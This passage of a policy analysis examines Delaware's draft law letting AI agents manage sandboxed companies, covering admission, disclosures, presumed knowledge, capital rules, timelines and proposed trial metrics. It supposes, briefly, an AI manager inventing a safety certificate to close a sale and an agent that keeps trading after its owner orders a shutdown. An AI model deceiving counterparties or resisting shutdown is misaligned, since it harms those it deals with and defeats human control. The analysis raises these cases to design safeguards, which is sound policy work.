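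Delaware also has money at stake. Taxes and fees on companies bring in more than $2 billion a year, about a third of the state's revenue, and Patibanda-Sanchez told the committee that a new kind of company would be a "huge benefit". The sandbox itself would add little, since each AIC would pay $1,000 a year and even 10,000 of them would bring in only $10 million, or half a percent of that $2 billion. The state would earn more if the AIC became permanent and popular, which gives it a reason to judge the trial favorably.

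Callahan mainly argues that AI agents are already trading and nobody is clearly accountable when they go wrong. He cited Morgan Stanley, which he said was granting agents access to stock trading platforms. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez similarly argue that a legal identity would give injured people a "defined target" to sue, and that without one, agents will move offshore or onto anonymous networks.

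This argument is weak for a case like the hospital's. Under UETA the order for 40,000 vials already counts as the hospital's act, so the supplier can sue the hospital, which has assets. If an AIC stood between them, the supplier would have to sue an entity with fewer assets. The argument works better for an agent with no traceable owner, but such an agent can't enter the sandbox, because every applicant has to be a Delaware business that will own the AIC. The trial can therefore show how well-behaved owners use the new form, but it can show very little about the ownerless agents that supporters worry about.

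It is also unclear why anyone would apply. In a 2023 essay in *Science*, Nay and a co-author argued that nothing in several states' laws clearly prevents an AI agent from running a company with no human in charge. An ordinary Delaware limited liability company (LLC) already protects its owners from its debts, and it needs no minimum capital or committee oversight. The AIC offers more certainty about the agent's position and a chance to escape some state regulations. But when Spotlight Delaware asked which regulations applicants might want to escape, neither Callahan nor Allan Kyle, another committee member, could foresee any.

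### Getting into the sandbox

A new committee would decide who gets in. Its ten voting members would be:

- the Secretary of State (as chair), the Attorney General, the Chief Justice of the state's Supreme Court and the chair of the AI Commission
- two Delaware lawyers and two people with experience of developing or using AI, all appointed by the Governor
- two people of any background, appointed by the Secretary of State

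Four legislators would attend without a vote. Decisions need six votes, so the committee could admit a company over the objections of both AI specialists. In Delaware the Governor appoints the Secretary of State, so at least seven of the ten would owe their seats to the Governor or to someone the Governor chose.

An applicant must describe its plan, the risks to its customers and the public, and how it would wind the business down. It must also swear that it has the technical ability to terminate its agent. The Secretary of State, or a deputy, has ten business days to check the application, consult any relevant agency and make a recommendation. The committee normally decides within 30 days of filing, though it can take another 30.

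That is fast for a decision about an AI system. The committee reviews paperwork to judge whether the application contains enough information to show a sound plan. It could also ask for a live demonstration in which an official orders a shutdown and watches the agent stop. This would take an afternoon and provide far better evidence than a sworn statement. The committee could also require independent testers' results on rare errors and manipulation.

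The applicant lists the state laws from which it wants an exemption. An agency that enforces one of those laws can refuse, and its refusal binds the committee. Criminal and consumer protection laws always apply, and the company can still owe damages. But no agency enforces contract law, so if an applicant asked for an exemption from part of Delaware's law on the sale of goods, only the committee could refuse. If the committee agreed, the company's customers would lose rights without being consulted. The simplest fix is to add contract law to the laws that always apply.

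An AIC could pursue any lawful business except banking. Spotlight Delaware asked Zeberkiewicz whether that included running a small nuclear power plant. He replied "fair enough" and said he didn't believe a company would do that in the real world. The committee could refuse such an application, but a list of excluded businesses would be safer than relying on six votes.

The draft also lets an AIC test its product only with a "counterparty", which it defines as a company, public body or other organisation, never an individual, so the hospital could buy from an AIC but a patient could not. This protects consumers during the trial, but it also means that good results would be no evidence that the form is safe for them, and a permanent law might well include them.

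### What the other side learns, and what it doesn't

Before dealing with the hospital, an AIC would have to disclose:

1. its owner's name and contact details
2. its registration number
3. that the state has authorised the test and that the owner has some protection from liability
4. that the state does not endorse the product
5. that the test is temporary, with its expected end date
6. where to complain
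7. that any dispute over the deal must go to Delaware's Court of Chancery, which specialises in business cases

If the hospital goes ahead after this disclosure, it is treated as having agreed to the court. But if its purchasing agent receives the message, perhaps no person there will see it. The drafters could require a named person to acknowledge the disclosure before the first order, but not before later ones.

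The list leaves out how much capital the AIC has and which AI model runs it, both of which a careful supplier or buyer would want to know. The owner has to summarise the agent's structure, abilities and training in the company's operating agreement, but that document need not be public. The owner may also change the agent without amending the agreement, unless the change would make the summary wrong. Andon Market, the AI-run shop in San Francisco, changed models within eight months. A two-year test could easily cover three different models under one name, and the committee would struggle to tell which of them its results described. Requiring the owner to log every change of model, with the date, would fix this with very little effort.

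The manager must document every action in a signed record, which would be very useful in a dispute. The owner must keep the records, including all of the agent's inputs and outputs, for at least two years after leaving the sandbox. But some claims against a dissolved AIC can start up to three years after it publishes a notice of dissolution, so a supplier that sued in the third year might find that the owner had lawfully deleted the records. The draft contract clause for the hospital had a six-year rule for this reason, and the bill could copy it.

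The Secretary of State could suspend an AIC at once, or order its dissolution, on reasonable grounds to believe that the owner has broken the rules or is about to. These grounds include anything "contrary to public policy". Stopping an agent halfway through its work leaves contracts unfinished, so the application must explain who would complete them. If the company only loses its AI manager, the owner runs the business and has 30 days to appoint another agent.

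### Presumed knowledge and intent

Section 81-103 of the draft determines what a supplier "knows" when only its software has seen the relevant facts, which neither UETA nor UNCITRAL's Model Law does. A court would presume that an AIC knows any fact that its agent "possesses, retains, or can derive from" its structure, abilities and training. It would also presume that the agent intended its actions and the consequences that an ordinarily careful person could have foreseen.

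Suppose an AIC supplies a hospital's drugs, and its records show three years of orders for 4,000 vials, but the hospital's agent now orders 40,000. Even if nobody at the AIC has read the records or the new order, a court would presume that the AIC knew the usual quantity. This makes the hospital's argument from mistake much stronger, because the hospital no longer has to find a person who noticed the error.

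If the hospital had instead bought through an AIC of its own, the court would presume that the agent intended to order 40,000 vials. The hospital's company would have to rebut that presumption before it could plead a mistake. The instruction to buy 4,000 might be enough to do so, but the drafters did not specify what evidence is sufficient. A business that moves its purchasing into an AIC would gain protection for its owner but find it harder to escape a bad order.

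The words "can derive from" are probably too broad. A large language model is trained on an enormous amount of text and, if asked the right question, could infer that a hospital of a certain size never needs 40,000 vials. Treating the company as knowing every such conclusion is the excess DeMott warned about in agency law. A narrower presumption would cover what the agent recorded about the transaction, plus what a competent sales clerk would have noticed in the same records. If judges applied section 81-103 in even a handful of sandbox disputes, drafters elsewhere would learn whether companies can rebut the presumption in practice.

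### Working the capital test

The owner's protection depends partly on whether the AIC is "adequately capitalized". Three of the conditions are broad: the company can continue as a going concern, has enough capital for its kind of business and can pay its debts on time. The other two are arithmetical. Let *A* be the company's total assets, *L* its liabilities (including debts that may never fall due) and *M* the minimum capital that the Secretary of State sets. The company needs

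*A* > *L* + *M*,

and it must hold cash, or investments nearly as safe, of at least *M*.

In this example, *M* is $250,000 and the hospital owns an AIC that buys its drugs. The company has assets of $600,000, including $300,000 in cash, and liabilities of $320,000. It needs assets of more than $570,000, so it passes. Then its agent orders the 40,000 vials, the hospital refuses them, and the company owes the supplier $80,000. Its liabilities rise to $400,000, so it now needs assets of more than $650,000 and is $50,000 short. Even if its accountants counted only half of the disputed claim, it would be $10,000 short.

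The supplier is in no danger yet, because $600,000 covers $400,000 of debt. For the hospital as owner, several things follow:

- It must put in slightly more than $50,000. If it doesn't, the supplier or any other creditor can enforce the payment on the company's behalf.
- It can't take money out of the company until the company passes the test again.
- It loses a defence for anything the agent does in the meantime. While an AIC is adequately capitalised, nobody can make the owner pay just by arguing that the company was the owner's instrument or agent. Once the company falls short, a claimant may make that argument, but still has to win it.
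- A creditor, the Secretary of State or the Attorney General can ask the Court of Chancery to dissolve the company.

In Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez's summary, the shield does not apply where the owner "fails to capitalize the company". The draft is milder, since a shortfall removes one defence but does not by itself make the owner liable for the company's debts. The defence also depends on the company's capital "at the time of the alleged action", which is unclear here because the order itself pushed the company below the required amount. Changing the wording to "immediately before" would make clear that capital is measured before the order.

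A larger loss exposes a conflict in the text. Suppose the agent's mistake had cost $1 million. Liabilities would be $1.32 million, the company would need more than $1.57 million, and the gap would be $970,000. Sections 81-402 and 81-403 require the owner to keep the company adequately capitalised and let creditors enforce that duty. Read literally, these sections would require the hospital to pay in the whole $970,000, leaving it with practically no limited liability. But under section 81-303 the owner is not liable for the company's debts "directly or indirectly, by way of contribution or otherwise", merely for being the owner. On that reading the creditors would share $600,000 and get about 45 cents in the dollar.

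Zeberkiewicz told Spotlight Delaware that the aim was to give the same protection as any limited liability company, which favours the second reading, but a supplier's lawyer would argue for the first. The trial might end without a court deciding the point, and the drafters could settle it now in a sentence. One sensible compromise would make the owner top up the company to a fixed maximum, such as twice the minimum capital, and require insurance, which is optional in the present draft, for losses above that.

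The owner's promise to pay also helps only if the owner has the money. An AIC's owner in the sandbox must itself be a Delaware business, so the people behind it can have a second layer of protection from liability. The applicant has to prove that it has enough capital when it applies, but the drafters did not clearly require it to keep enough capital afterward.

### Twenty-four months, thirty months and thirty-six

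Each test can last up to 24 months from the day the company gets its registration number. The sandbox must open within six months of enactment and closes 30 months after it opens. The Act expires 36 months after enactment. The committee's final report is due within six months of the end of the last test.

Suppose the Governor signs the bill on 1 July 2027.

| | Sandbox opens on the day of signing | Sandbox opens at the six-month limit |
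|---|---|---|
| Opening | 1 July 2027 | 1 January 2028 |
| Last registration that allows a full 24-month test | 1 January 2028 | 1 July 2028 |
| Sandbox closes | 1 January 2030 | 1 July 2030 |
| Final report due, if a test runs to the end | 1 July 2030 | 1 January 2031 |
| Act expires | 1 July 2030 | 1 July 2030 |

The first column is unrealistic, because the state would still have to appoint the committee, write the application form and set a fee. In the second column, the final report may come six months after the Act, the committee and the legal duty to write it have all expired. Companies also have only six months to register if they want the full test. One that registered on 1 January 2029 would get 18 months, and the least experienced applicants would presumably be among those registering late.

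Delaware's regular legislative session ends on 30 June, so legislators who wanted to avoid a lapse on 1 July 2030 would have to vote while tests were still running and before anyone had to report the results. They would not have the "full record for deciding how to legislate" that Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez write that the time limit leaves them. The committee may publish interim reports but is not required to.

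Some duties would also continue after the law expired. A company may take up to 60 days to wind down its test after the test period ends, its owner must keep records for two more years, and creditors may still be suing. Ordinary rules on lapsed statutes would probably preserve existing debts. It is much less clear who could demand a log once the committee no longer existed, or whether an AIC would still exist as a company.

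An extra year would solve most of this. If the Act expired on 1 July 2031, legislators would receive a January report at the start of a session and have six months to use it. The bill should also require an interim report halfway through, and state that the rules on debts, records and winding up continue until the last AIC has closed.

### The critics and the replies

People are right to worry about Norm Ai's role, because it sells AI agents and has led the work on a framework for businesses that use them. Nothing in the draft would stop the company from applying to the sandbox, or one of its employees from filling one of the committee's two AI seats. No provision addresses committee members' conflicts of interest, though state ethics rules may cover some of them. The public record does not show which provisions, if any, Norm Ai wrote. Someone who builds these systems did have to be involved,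 and the company's defenders can add that it published its support under its own name. Delaware could still bar Norm Ai from the first round of admissions to the sandbox.

A related problem is that the Secretary of State would have so many roles. This official, who has promoted the plan in the press, would receive the fees, set the minimum capital, recommend applicants, chair the committee that admits them and suspend those that misbehave. An owner who objected to a suspension would appeal to that same committee. Moving the appeal to another body would be easy.

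That matters more because the committee's decisions on admissions and suspensions are final. The draft excludes judicial review under the state's Administrative Procedures Act and any other appeal. It also frees the committee from the usual rulemaking procedures, so the committee could change the sandbox's requirements without asking for public comment. There is a decent argument for this in a short trial, since nobody has a right to an exemption, a lawsuit over one refusal could use up half the available time, and contract disputes would still go to the Court of Chancery. The argument is weaker when the state orders a working business with employees and debts to dissolve. A single quick appeal, limited to those orders, would be a small burden on the programme.

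The Chief Justice might also have to judge a company that he or she had voted to admit, because appeals from the Court of Chancery go to the Delaware Supreme Court. The Chief Justice could send a deputy to the committee or withdraw from the case, but it would be simpler to give the committee seat to a retired judge.

Quinn points out that whatever companies submit to the committee, including applications and periodic reports, would be exempt from Delaware's public records law, and that the members would have to keep it confidential. Some secrecy is reasonable, since an application may contain trade secrets or describe an agent's weaknesses that attackers could use. But the secrecy also covers the list of laws a company wants to escape, which is unlikely to be a trade secret and which a supplier should be able to read before deciding whether to deal with an AIC. Delaware could publish the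 laws each company is exempt from, its capital and a monthly count of failures, while keeping the technical detail private.

TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026) reports the objection that has received the most attention. Andrew Baker, a law professor at Berkeley, told the *Financial Times* that the liability shield looked too generous and that its supporters had not adequately justified it. His objection seems wrong when the AIC is compared with an ordinary LLC, because only the AIC has a capital requirement.

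Baker's criticism is more persuasive when we consider that the company has no human manager. A human manager who cheats a supplier is personally liable for the fraud and may go to prison, whatever protection the owners have. An AI manager has no money to lose and no reason to fear prison. Under the draft, owners are liable if they "used" the AIC for fraud or a wilful violation of law, or let it do business that they should have known was outside its stated purpose. Suppose the agent invents a safety certificate to close a sale, and the owner knew nothing about it. A court would presume that the agent intended the deception. The draft makes the agent a legal agent of the company, so the company would probably owe damages, but no person would. The victim would therefore have less protection than if people managed the company, even though the owners' liability is limited in both cases. Making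 owners liable for fraud that reasonable monitoring would have caught would restore some of that protection.

On 26 October 2026 James Comer, the Republican chairman of the House Oversight Committee, wrote to Governor Matt Meyer asking for documents about the plan, including safety assessments and details of industry's involvement. He warned that the inquiry could lead to federal legislation restricting what states do about AI. The request for safety assessments is justified because applicants would describe the risks of their own products, and no independent body would have to assess them. But a federal ban would be a poor remedy if Delaware's trial remained small and confined to willing businesses, because it would also prevent Congress from learning from the trial.

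### What earlier sandboxes have shown

Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) opened the best-known sandbox in 2016, for financial technology firms. *Inside the Regulatory Sandbox* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2020), published by the Bank for International Settlements, an organisation of central banks, compared firms that had entered the sandbox with firms that had not. After entering, firms raised about 15% more capital, and entry made them about 50% more likely to raise any.

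The study measured access to investment, not whether customers lost money, whether the firms' products were good, or whether Britain ended up with better rules. The finding is encouraging for Delaware because it suggests that a sandbox can attract serious businesses. It is also a warning, because investors evidently treat admission as good news about a firm, and suppliers may do the same with an AIC despite the notice that the state does not endorse it.

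The FCA's own review in 2017 has a similar limit. The FCA had accepted 50 of the 146 applications in the first two rounds, and about 90% of the first-round firms that finished their tests were going on to a wider launch. These figures are respectable for a programme meant to help new firms, but a launch rate can't show whether the rules the FCA relaxed had been useful protections, because harmful products can launch too.

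Utah's sandbox for legal services is a closer model. In 2020 the state's Supreme Court began letting companies with non-lawyer owners, and some software, provide legal help under supervision. Participants had to report their services and complaints regularly, and the court's office published summary figures, so Utah at least tried to count harm. But complaints leave out harm that people don't notice, such as the worse prices that weaker models got in *Project Deal*. The court first planned a two-year pilot and in 2021 extended it to seven years, which suggests that Delaware's 30 months may be too short.

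Sandboxes of every kind also face a fairness objection. Knight and Mitchell (2020) argue in *The Sandbox Paradox* that a firm inside one gets a privilege its competitors lack. If an AIC could sell drugs without the licence every other supplier needs, it might win customers for that reason alone, and its success would not be evidence that an AI agent manages well.

### Results that should decide the law's future

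A company in Delaware's sandbox gets an AI manager, a liability shield and perhaps an exemption from some regulation, all at the same time. If it then makes more bad orders than its rivals, nobody will know which change was responsible. The legislature mainly needs to find out whether the shield makes owners careless. To test this, the state could run the same agents for a few months in ordinary companies whose owners had agreed to cover every loss, then move them into AICs. A rise in errors after the move would suggest that the shield had made owners careless. If more companies applied than the committee could supervise, the committee could also choose their starting dates by lottery and compare the early entrants with those still waiting.

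The trial needs about 30,000 orders to distinguish an error rate of one in 1,000 from two in 1,000, as the example of licensed testers showed. Ten companies would each have to place about 30 orders a week for two years. If all ten used the same model, one fault could spoil everybody's results, so the committee should admit a mixture of models.

Some companies also have to fail for the state to learn who goes unpaid, and two years may be too short for that to happen naturally. The Court of Chancery could rehearse a failure, with an invented loss of $1 million, to see whether a receiver could find the company's assets, read its agent's log and finish its contracts.

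The thresholds in this table are judgements, and a legislature more worried about creditors would make them stricter.

| Measure | Adopt | Change | Abandon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad orders | No more common than when the same agents work in ordinary companies | More common in one type of business: exclude it or raise its capital | More than twice as common overall |
| Debts of failed AICs | Capital and insurance cover all of them | Small shortfalls: raise the minimum or require more insurance | Owners repeatedly leave large debts unpaid |
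| Surprise shutdown drills | Every agent stops within an hour and a person takes over its contracts | Agents stop, but their orders go astray | An agent goes on trading and its owner can't stop it |
| Exemptions | Companies need few or none | Most need the same one: consider changing that law for everyone | Companies succeed mainly by escaping rules that protect others |
| Demand | Enough companies join to produce 30,000 orders | Too few join: run the trial for longer | Businesses still prefer ordinary companies after an extension |

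The rules should be adopted permanently only if every row shows a good result, and a single result in the last column should normally end the programme. Even complete success would support a permanent law only for deals between organisations that are about as large as the deals the companies made in the trial, and extending the law to consumers would require a second trial.

The committee should publish its thresholds before it admits the first company. By 2030 the state will be collecting fees, the owners will have customers, and Norm Ai will have a product to sell to them. All three will then find it easier to argue that a disappointing figure was good enough.
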